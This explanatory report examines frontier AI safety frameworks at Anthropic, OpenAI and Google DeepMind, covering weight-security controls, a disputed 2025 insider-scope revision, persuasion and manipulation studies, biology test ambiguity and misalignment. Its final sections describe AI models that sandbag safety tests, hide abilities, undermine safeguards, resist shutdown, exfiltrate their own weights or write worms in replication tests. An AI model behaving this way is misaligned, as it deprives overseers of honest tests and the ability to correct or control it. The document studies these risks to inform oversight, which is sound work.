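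By May 2025 Anthropic had reported more than 100 new controls. Under one, called two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval. A hacker who steals one employee's password therefore can't reach the weights. Access also expires automatically. Another control blocks company laptops from running any program that Anthropic has not approved. Engineers must also cryptographically sign changes to the most sensitive code, and some changes need additional reviewers. Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine reviews so that they don't slow engineers down much.

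Security and "security-adjacent" staff made up 5.2 percent of employees, just above the bottom of the expected range.

Most of this is good engineering, not new research. Anthropic describes many of the controls as practices already established at other security-conscious organisations. Some also predate the levels, since the company discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post, two months before it published its first policy. It also had a commercial reason to protect its weights, regardless of the levels. It presents only one measure, a limit on outgoing bandwidth, as more unusual and experimental, and that measure does not appear in the October 2024 plan.

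### Why a slow connection protects a large file

The weights of frontier models take up terabytes, according to RAND in 2024, while a model's answers are very small files. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, which makes stealing the whole file slow but still lets the company send out answers.

The time *T* that a thief needs is the size of the file *S* divided by the speed of the outgoing connection *R*:

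*T* = *S* / *R*

To steal a 2-terabyte model, a thief has to move 2 trillion bytes. Network speeds are normally given in bits, and at eight bits per byte that is 16 trillion bits. For comparison, a 1,000-token answer is about 750 words, or roughly 5,000 bytes.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Answers the same connection could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 250,000 per second |
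| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2,500 per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 250 per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 25 per second |

These figures are illustrative and are not Anthropic's actual limits. Slowing the copying can help even after a thief has broken in, because it gives the security team days to notice unusual traffic and cut it off. A team confident of noticing within a week, for example, has to keep the total outgoing speed below about 26 megabits per second. The same limit protects larger models better, since a 10-terabyte model takes five times as long to copy.

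The protection is weaker in practice than in the table, partly because a popular service needs a fast connection. At 10,000 answers a second, it would send out about 50 million bytes a second. A thief who used only 1 percent of that capacity could hide among the ordinary traffic and copy the weights in about 46 days, so the company would need to recognise suspicious traffic as well as limit total volume. Compressing the weights from 16 bits per number to 4 would cut the time by three-quarters, though it would somewhat reduce the model's quality. A network limit also does not stop someone who carries a disk out of the building or has permission to change the limit.

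RAND reported a "heated debate" among security experts about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND put hardware-enforced limits at SL4, a level above the one that most resembles ASL-3.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its own controls as preliminary. It expected to lower its limits on outbound data over time until a thief could hardly avoid detection, even after badly compromising the company's systems. To set the limits, engineers first had to find out what data was leaving and why, which Anthropic said had already helped them detect and respond to other problems.

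### The change of 14 May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, calling the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. Until then, the security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning employees who were both very capable and working for a state. The new footnote excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", so an insider now had to meet only one of the two descriptions to be out of scope.

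The footnote also defined "sophisticated" unusually, by an insider's access rather than skill. It included anyone with standing access to the systems that handle the weights and anyone who could request temporary access. An expert hacker in the finance department who could not request access would be a "basic" insider, whom the standard still had to stop. A research engineer who could request access and wanted to sell the weights to a criminal group would be out of scope, though the old wording appears to have covered the same engineer.

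The day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). By his account, Anthropic gave one reason for each of the two capability levels that require ASL-3 security. It said that theft of the model contributes little to the risk that amateurs will build weapons with AI, and that the risks from a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job don't depend on theft.

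The weapons argument is fairly strong, because an amateur who wants help with a pathogen is unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer. Greenblatt had some sympathy with it, but pointed out that other people may steal a model because it is valuable, and that it could then spread widely and reach the amateurs.

Greenblatt found the reasoning about AI research much weaker. The security standard for that level has to suffice until a model reaches the next level, which under version 2.2 was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model just short of that would be very valuable to a less careful developer or a hostile government, whose own research it could speed up. He thought the entry-level threshold should perhaps have required ASL-4 security from the start.

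He also doubted that the company could exempt these employees and still be well protected from outside criminals. Hackers usually get in by taking over an employee's account or computer and using that person's access. A year earlier, RAND had written that defences against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees partly for this reason, so the new ASL-3 standard fell short of SL3 on this point. Two-party control still obstructs such an employee, but Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences would be enough.

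The size of the exemption depends on how many people can get access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic has not said how many can, and Greenblatt guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff. He saw another problem with exempting them. Employees can easily judge a company's security by asking how they would steal the weights themselves, but if the standard doesn't cover them, they can't cite an easy way to do it as a violation of the standard. Readers have since disagreed about whether "insiders" includes staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models.

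### Was the bar lowered to fit what was ready?

The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had briefly broken its own policy, which required the stronger security once the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level. If its defences that day met the new wording but not the old, Anthropic was out of compliance until it changed the wording. Greenblatt acknowledged possible innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or it might have found a gap in a late security review and covered it in some other way until the change.

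He also credited the company with publicly logging its revisions, with a marked-up copy of the changes, so "quietly" is a little harsh. He thought that other companies had weaker commitments, and that a temporary lapse in security for Claude Opus 4 would not itself have been very dangerous. His larger complaint was that outsiders had no way to check.

One Anthropic staff member later replied to critics online that the company would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident. The standard sets out which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop, and Anthropic may defend against others too. But that was also true before the change, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic needed to rewrite the footnote.

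According to Karnofsky's February 2026 account, people at Anthropic had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed it was meant to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them. Others thought the standard was lower and did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thought the stricter version was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the lower one even without bandwidth limits.

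If he is right, the revision settled an internal disagreement in favour of the version Anthropic could meet. That supports the critics' main claim, because the old text, read literally, was stricter, and Anthropic dropped it just before it would have applied. The public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic was ever out of compliance, and it leaves the lead time unclear. The security was ready in time for Claude Opus 4 under the new wording but may have been late under the old wording, in which case Anthropic closed the gap by changing the requirement.

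There is a case for the easier target, because stopping an engineer who has legitimate access could require a second person to read every command the engineer runs on the weights, or researchers to work on computers with no internet connection. RAND's experts disagreed about whether companies should cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Anthropic could have made this argument openly in 2024, before it had a deadline.

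### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In February 2025, Google DeepMind filled the gap in its first framework by tying each Critical Capability Level to one of RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 for its levels on weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it.

For weapons, Google DeepMind's target is lower than Anthropic's, even after the insider change. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. For AI research, Google DeepMind's target is higher in one respect, because SL3 covers employees with access to the weights and ASL-3 doesn't. The comparison is rough, since the two companies define their research thresholds differently, but it suggests that Google DeepMind shared Greenblatt's view that theft matters more for research automation than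 for amateur weapons.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires security controls that meet a "High standard" for models at its High level. OpenAI defined this standard itself, mainly as a list of practices such as layered defences and access management, and did not tie it to a RAND level. Such a list is easier to audit than a promise to stop a certain kind of thief, but a company can complete it and still have weights that are easy to steal.

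### Karnofsky's mixed verdict

Karnofsky calls the RSP's effect on security a mix of success and failure. He credits the policy with a concerted company-wide effort to reach ASL-3, faster growth in security capacity, and much more work on bandwidth limits than Anthropic would otherwise have done. He thinks the added capacity was clearly good and the bandwidth limits were a reasonable bet that others could fairly dispute.

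He has more doubts about the emphasis on model weights, which he had encouraged and for which he takes some of the blame. Protecting weights from the strongest attackers was harder than he had realized. Concentrating on weights may also have led Anthropic to neglect what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. Anthropic's later public safety goals emphasize these improvements more, alongside some long-shot security research.

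RAND's experts had reached a similar view before ASL-3 took effect. They overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of modern, well-implemented security foundations, which let a security team see and control what happens on its systems. Without them, specialised protections for weights are less effective, because an attacker can look for another copy on a less secure machine.

The techniques and know-how that make AI systems better are also worth stealing, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to them. They are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A bandwidth limit that makes stealing a 2-terabyte model take six months would let a 100-kilobyte design document out in less than a second.

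## Persuasion, biology tests and what thresholds can measure

Karnofsky worried that Anthropic's focus on model weights had crowded out less glamorous security work. Critics of safety frameworks have a similar worry about risks in general, that companies may work hardest on the dangers they can measure, whether or not those are the worst ones. This would be an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

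The complaint mostly appears in pieces, and the closest to a full published version seems to be *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong", and he thinks a company that defends only against threats it can describe in detail is bound to fail.

The argument is that a capability level works only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it, so the people who write frameworks choose risks that have tests. Once a level can delay a release, work on its safeguards gets priority over other safety work for staff and computing power. Researchers also improve the tests for that risk, which makes the risk easier to keep in the framework's next version. A risk without a test gets no deadline and misses out on the research that might have produced a test, even if nobody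 has decided that the risk is small.

Neglecting some risks is a serious fault in the frameworks only if those risks are large and the levels draw effort away from them. If the levels only add effort elsewhere, the frameworks are incomplete but do no damage. Persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework, and biological weapons, which all three companies track, are useful test cases.

### How OpenAI decides what to track

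OpenAI's 2023 framework included persuasion as a category. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. Mowshowitz summarises the High level as the skill of a "country-wide change agent". He had thought the category was one of the framework's best features because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

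In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks and published five criteria for tracking a capability, all of which the risk it creates must meet. OpenAI gave no score for persuasion on the individual criteria, so the last two columns of the table are an interpretation of the public evidence.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Persuasion | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
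| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm | A long path, through votes or unrest | A short path, through a novice with an expert adviser |
| Measurable | Tests closely track the potential for that harm | Tests track changes of opinion | Tests track knowledge better than laboratory success |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI's stated ground for leaving it out | Clearly possible |
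| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost, or for that kind of attacker, with tools from about 2021 | Propaganda is old, but private conversation with millions of people is new | Depends on how much models help novices |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it | Slow, but possibly hard to undo | Fast and hard to contain |

Capabilities that meet the criteria become Tracked Categories, which are currently biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests new frontier models for these capabilities before release and must have safeguards when a model crosses a level.

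Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria can become Research Categories. For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve measurement, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. This partly answers the streetlight critique, since OpenAI commits to building tests where it has none. The commitment is weaker than the one for tracked capabilities, though, because OpenAI can release models before the tests exist.

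Nuclear and radiological weapons are the clearest case of a risk that lost its tracked status for lack of measurement. OpenAI moved them from its tracked list to its research list, explaining that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material, which are a good reason to worry less about a chatbot's advice. Mowshowitz accepted the change as reasonable prioritising.

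### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI gave several reasons for removing persuasion, none of them about whether it could be measured. It said that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and cited its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It said it already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigated influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Finally, it said the framework was for severe harms, and persuasion did not fit its definition of them. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through these rules and investigations from then on.

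OpenAI created its Research Categories partly for capabilities it could not yet measure rigorously, so it could have put persuasion there if measurement had been the main obstacle. It left persuasion off both lists, which makes persuasion a weaker example of the streetlight effect than it first appears.

However, measurement may have mattered indirectly, through the definition of severe harm. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A propaganda campaign that swings an election may kill nobody, and there is no agreed way to estimate the damage in dollars. However badly it damages the country's politics, it counts as severe harm only if someone can connect it to a later war or economic collapse.

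Outside experts disagreed about the removal. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous for some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought OpenAI's terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with the problem. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than weapons or cyberattacks. This is close to arguing that persuasion should be removed because it is hard to measure, an argument OpenAI did not make.

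OpenAI's harsher critics were also divided. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a long and mostly unfavourable review, described the company as very untrustworthy on safety but agreed with its decision to drop persuasion. The reviewer was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but much less about models that change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

Mowshowitz thought the change was indefensible. He found only one technical ground for it in the criteria, which require harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can notice and repair, but argued that persuasion could prevent that repair. People persuaded by a model would not want to undo its influence, and a sufficiently persuasive model could also convince its testers that it wasn't very persuasive. He did not see how a societal response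 could cope with a model at OpenAI's old Critical level.

The disagreement is largely about which models the framework is for. OpenAI's reasons fit the influence operations of 2025, which needed many accounts and messages, so investigators could find them and shut them down. Mowshowitz is talking about much stronger future models. OpenAI kept Critical levels for biology and cybersecurity although it had no model near them, so it is odd to judge the risk from persuasion mainly by how people were then using models to persuade. But nobody has shown that it is possible to convince almost anyone of almost anything, whereas deadly pathogens already exist.

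### Better than the best human persuaders

Fourteen months after OpenAI removed persuasion, researchers from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published the strongest measurement of AI persuasion so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The human competitors included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships.

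The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to speed, which let it produce much more information in each conversation. When they limited it to human reply speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The contests also took place in text, which may not suit people who work door to door.

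The results are far from OpenAI's old Critical level. Giving to a children's charity is not against most people's interests, and a tie under equal conditions suggests that the model has no secret method of control. The results come closer to the old High level, although persuading people in conversation is different from changing a country's direction. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a model like this had reached High, and to hold it back if its safeguards did not lower the score. The 2025 framework does not require OpenAI to make that decision.

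This result also weakens the claim that researchers neglect whatever the frameworks leave out. A government institute ran a large and careful study of persuasion even though no company's capability level required it. But a study, unlike a framework, does not commit a company to any particular response.

### Manipulation in Google's framework and in Europe

By contrast, Google DeepMind announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The definition gives no number for how much change counts as substantial.

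The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls this level exploratory. It recommends a security level slightly above RAND's SL2, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google expects that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself, so it thinks more expensive security would not be worth the harm to innovation. OpenAI left persuasion out altogether for similar reasons. Google kept the level but made the security requirement lighter, so someone at least has to check whether models reach it.

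The European Union also kept manipulation on the list, after considering demoting it. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft code of practice for AI companies that made previously mandatory tests for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), appeared in July and gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers who follow it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks themselves, which guards against searching only where tests already exist.

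The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a non-profit, welcomed the code's inclusion of democratic processes under manipulation risk but said the wording was too abstract and lacked "actionable clarity". It wanted the code to name concrete threats to elections, such as vote suppression. So even a group that wants more attention for hard-to-measure risks asked for the code to be more specific.

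OpenAI's response to the code shows that naming a risk achieves little without a threshold. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe. Harmful manipulation is back as one of four risk categories. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says it may be better to monitor how people use a model after release than to test the model beforehand. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks, but that framework still omits persuasion. In principle, OpenAI would refuse to release a model whose remaining risk was unacceptable, but without a tier for manipulation it is hard to know when the risk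 from manipulation would reach that point.

The Preparedness Framework may change again. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### What a manipulation test can and can't settle

Google DeepMind's level led to unusually large experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The paper distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion, which gives people reasons and lets them think. A manipulator tries to get around their thinking, for example by frightening them or exploiting a bias.

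Each participant first rated a view from 0 to 100. The subject was a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had secret instructions to push them towards one side. In half of these conversations the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in the other half they told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards the participants rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and charities, and told people so at the end.

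On public policy, the model changed people's views more than the cards did. It used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its responses when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when not, but the instruction made no significant difference to how many people it influenced. On health, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing leanings. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

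A company that wanted to turn these results into a threshold would have to choose a country and a subject, and that choice could decide whether the model passed. Using software to count manipulative phrases would be cheaper, but the count did not reliably predict whether people changed their minds. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found a similar problem in 13,590 test scenarios without human subjects. They ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. Six models is a small sample, but the results suggest that a model's behaviour in a negotiation game is almost no help in predicting its behaviour in other work.

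Realistic tests of manipulation therefore need people, as *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out, while companies can run many other dangerous-capability tests on the model alone. Involving people makes testing slower and more expensive. In 2025 OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. It did not mention the difficulty of automating manipulation tests when it explained why it removed persuasion, but that difficulty is an obvious practical reason to focus on other risks.

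Experiments also cannot ethically cause the harm that the thresholds are about. Akbulut and colleagues could measure whether someone gave up part of a $3 bonus, but not whether a country would elect a dictator. This gap is a reason to treat manipulation thresholds with caution, but it also exists in biology, where companies set thresholds anyway.

### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic found that its biology tests could no longer show which side of a threshold a model was on, even though biology is supposed to be well understood, with dozens of question sets available to companies and a clear threat model. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either.

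A small calculation shows why a test stops being informative. Suppose that 95 percent of models above the threshold pass, but only 10 percent of models below it do. Someone who started out thinking that a model was equally likely to be above or below should, after it passes, put the chance that it is above at:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90 percent

Now suppose that models have learned so much general biology that 80 percent of those below the threshold pass too. The same result now gives:

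0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent

This is hardly better than the starting guess. The figures are illustrative, but the problem is general. The test became less useful because models improved while the questions stayed the same.

The best remedy is to watch what novices can do in a real laboratory, but earlier public studies had been very small, very short or both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a much larger study, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers committed to an analysis plan before learning who had been in which group.

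Of the people with language models, 5.2 percent (4 of 77) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 percent (5 of 76) of those with only the internet. In a later analysis that pooled results from the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the model made success less likely, to 2.62.

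The headline numbers don't rule out the possibility that models help. There were so few successes that, by a rough calculation, the data fit anything from models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to models nearly tripling it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, some four times as many as they had. The pooled estimate uses more of the data and points towards a modest benefit, but the researchers chose that analysis afterwards, and its range includes no benefit.

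Karnofsky's hypothetical tripwire was a more than 10 percent chance that a novice would succeed. The comparison with this trial is loose, because his attacker would have to do more than the participants did. But even if a trial of this size matched his scenario exactly, it would be hard to tell whether the success rate was above 10 percent, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 percent.

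Timing was another problem, because the researchers tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026. That month, Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial itself and found the results ambiguous. Quick tests can keep up with new models, but they can't settle the question.

### How biology got its safeguards anyway

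Anthropic built safeguards against biological weapons despite the ambiguity, because its policy treated doubt as a reason for protection. OpenAI writes in its 2026 document that it has also treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

This matters for the streetlight critique because it means a company can make a capability level work without a decisive test, as long as it has a rule for what to do when tests are inconclusive. A similar rule for persuasion would already have effects, since after the British experiments it would be difficult to rule out that frontier models are at least as persuasive as skilled professionals.

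However, Anthropic found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act as well. A company can take precautions against a danger it can't demonstrate, but it is much harder to get a rival to do the same.

### Did naming the risks get more work done?

Defenders of the frameworks reply that a narrow, named goal gets results that a broad one does not. The biology classifiers support this, since Anthropic went well beyond general refusal training once it had to protect one subject against one kind of attacker before a release.

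In 2025 OpenAI also removed its least measurable category, "unknown unknowns", which its 2023 framework had used to track dangers that nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz regretted this because he thinks preparing for unidentified threats is the whole point of such a framework. The reviewer who agreed with dropping persuasion replied that "unknown unknowns" had never made sense as a category and that OpenAI had ignored it, which would mean it prompted no work.

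Google's manipulation level is harder to interpret. It covers a risk that is difficult to measure, and Google DeepMind soon published large human studies of it. But Flynn and colleagues say the level built on the company's earlier manipulation research. When Google announced the level, a Google DeepMind representative told Axios, for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that the company had already developed new tests involving human participants. So the tests came at least partly before the level, as the streetlight critique predicts. The European code had come out two months earlier and may also have affected the timing. The level probably added a reason to run the tests on each important new model and publish the results, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro.

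So far that work has produced better measurements of manipulation, but no safeguard comparable to the biology classifiers. One reason may be that safeguards are easier to test for biology than for manipulation. Anthropic could measure how well its classifiers worked even while it was unsure how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was, so its engineers had numbers to improve.

It is much less clear what a safeguard against persuasion would block. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that models persuade people by supplying more information faster, the most persuasive answers may look just like good ones. A filter could catch threats and false urgency, but in Google DeepMind's experiments on public policy, the model was about as effective when it used far fewer of these tactics. Limiting the length and speed of replies might work better, but it would make the product worse for everyone.

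The streetlight critique is therefore right about where companies have built safeguards, but there is little evidence that researchers left persuasion for biology. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion after removing it from its framework, and other organisations have since published more on it. The more visible loss is that OpenAI's releases no longer depend on any team's work on persuasion.

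## How misalignment came late into three companies' frameworks

Misalignment is about as hard to test for as persuasion, but it moved in the opposite direction, from the margins of the frameworks towards being a required part of them. A misaligned model can do harm without anyone misusing it. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned this danger in 2023, but the three companies did little more about it in their frameworks until early 2025, when they all published revisions within ten weeks.

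| Date | Framework | Wording | Safeguard required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | "Autonomy and replication": models may act against the intent of designers or users | At ASL-3, staff check logs of internal use for unexpected actions by the model. For ASL-4, a non-binding sketch |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | A "model autonomy" category, and one sentence on whether a model is "sufficiently aligned" | At Critical, "dependable evidence" of alignment, with no method |
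| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | Mainly misuse | None specific to misalignment |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | "Models pursuing misaligned goals" | Anthropic expects to require an affirmative case at a new AI research threshold |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | "Deceptive alignment" | Detection and monitoring |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.1 | The same risk, tied to models that can do an entry-level researcher's job | An affirmative case, now a firm requirement |
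| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | A "misaligned model" that gets round human control | For models at High in cybersecurity, misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | "Autonomous internal sabotage" | Unchanged |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Models that may resist shutdown or control | Wider safety reviews |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Stealth and situational awareness" | Periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if the remaining risk is too high |

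### From a mention to a requirement

Anthropic listed two sources of catastrophe in its first policy. One was misuse, and the other was the possibility that models would spread on their own and, because the methods for steering them are imperfect, act against their designers' intentions. Anthropic (2023) also mentioned both in the post announcing the policy.

Almost none of the ASL-3 measures dealt with the second danger. Anthropic reasoned that an ASL-3 model probably could not survive in the outside world or get past even simple security to steal its own weights, so the main threat was still theft by people. The exception was a promise to keep logs of internal use for at least 30 days and check them for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". For ASL-4, Anthropic considered alarms that would trigger a shutdown if a model tried to copy out its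 weights or alter a training run. It also considered making an affirmative case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. It called these ideas an early guess and did not commit to them.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, a model that passed its self-replication test would no longer trigger ASL-3 safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic no longer thought that this level of ability needed ASL-3. The new ASL-3 deployment standard concerned people who misuse the model. But Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research, and wrote that it expected to require a strong affirmative case about misaligned goals at that threshold. It promised details once its models could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

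In March 2025, eighteen months after it first named the danger, Anthropic supplied those details and changed "expect" to "will". The company would now have to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

OpenAI's first framework had a single sentence on alignment, which the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes. To protect against Critical risk, OpenAI needed dependable evidence that a model "does not initiate 'critical'-risk-level tasks unless explicitly instructed to do so". The reviewer pointed out that a model that met this condition would be close to safe, but that OpenAI had not explained how anyone could tell whether a model met it or how sure they had to be. He didn't think the company was taking the sentence seriously.

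In April 2025 OpenAI split its old autonomy category into three. It kept tracking AI self-improvement and moved the other two, replication and carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to its research list. It also added two new items to that list, sandbagging (performing differently on safety tests than in real use) and undermining safeguards. OpenAI defined these two by a model's "ability and propensity", while it defined every tracked category by ability alone. The research list has no thresholds, so the risks that depend on a model's tendencies have none.

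Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, *The Frontier Safety Framework*) and added deceptive alignment nine months later (Google DeepMind, 2025). A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and tests while pursuing other aims. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to cases where models may resist human shutdown or control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation and shutdown risks* (2025).

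### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability levels depend on tests of what a model can do. These tests work reasonably well for misuse, because some people already want to cause harm and a model that can help them is dangerous whatever its own tendencies. For a model to cause harm through misalignment, it needs both the ability and the tendency to do so, and a capability test only measures the ability.

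In Anthropic's 2023 replication test, testers would give a model a computer with internet access, five sample tasks and up to about $1,000 of computation per attempt. One task was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service at a mistyped web address and steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) directed by a language model. A model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and would reach the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

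Anthropic set this bar low on purpose. A model that succeeds on one try in ten has a good chance of passing a task:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Anthropic thought that developers could easily improve such a model until it succeeded far more often. But each task was an instruction, so a pass would show that the model could write a worm when told to, not whether it would write one unprompted.

Anthropic also planned to train the test model to be as helpful as possible so that it wouldn't refuse, and OpenAI tests versions of its models that hardly ever refuse. This is the right choice when testing for misuse, because someone who stole the model would remove the refusals too, but it causes a problem for misalignment tests, because the tested model no longer has the same tendencies as the deployed one.

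Testing for a tendency directly is harder than testing for an ability. One success proves that a model can do something, but no number of clean runs proves that it never will. Suppose that a model takes a seriously harmful action once in every million tasks. The chance that 10,000 test tasks reveal nothing is:

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

If a model takes a harmful action about once in every million tasks, it will do so about 100 times when customers give it 100 million tasks. These figures are illustrative and assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a misaligned ASL-4 model might be aware enough to hide its abilities from some tests.

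The companies also had no agreed safeguard to require. Anthropic could commit to weapons safeguards before it had built them because it knew that success would mean experts trying to get dangerous help and failing. It didn't know what success would look like for alignment. As late as 2025, OpenAI warned that many of the possible safeguards it listed needed further research.

Misalignment also seemed further off than the other dangers. In 2023 Anthropic said it was focusing its tests on the catastrophes "most likely to arise first" for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. A year later its examples of future risks included an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals. In 2025 OpenAI judged its threat models for replication and long-range autonomy too immature for full tracking, but it also wrote that its systems were becoming more agentic, meaning able to act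 on their own over many steps. This change, rather than better measurement, may explain why all three companies revised their frameworks at about the same time, since nobody had yet found a reliable way to measure a model's tendencies.

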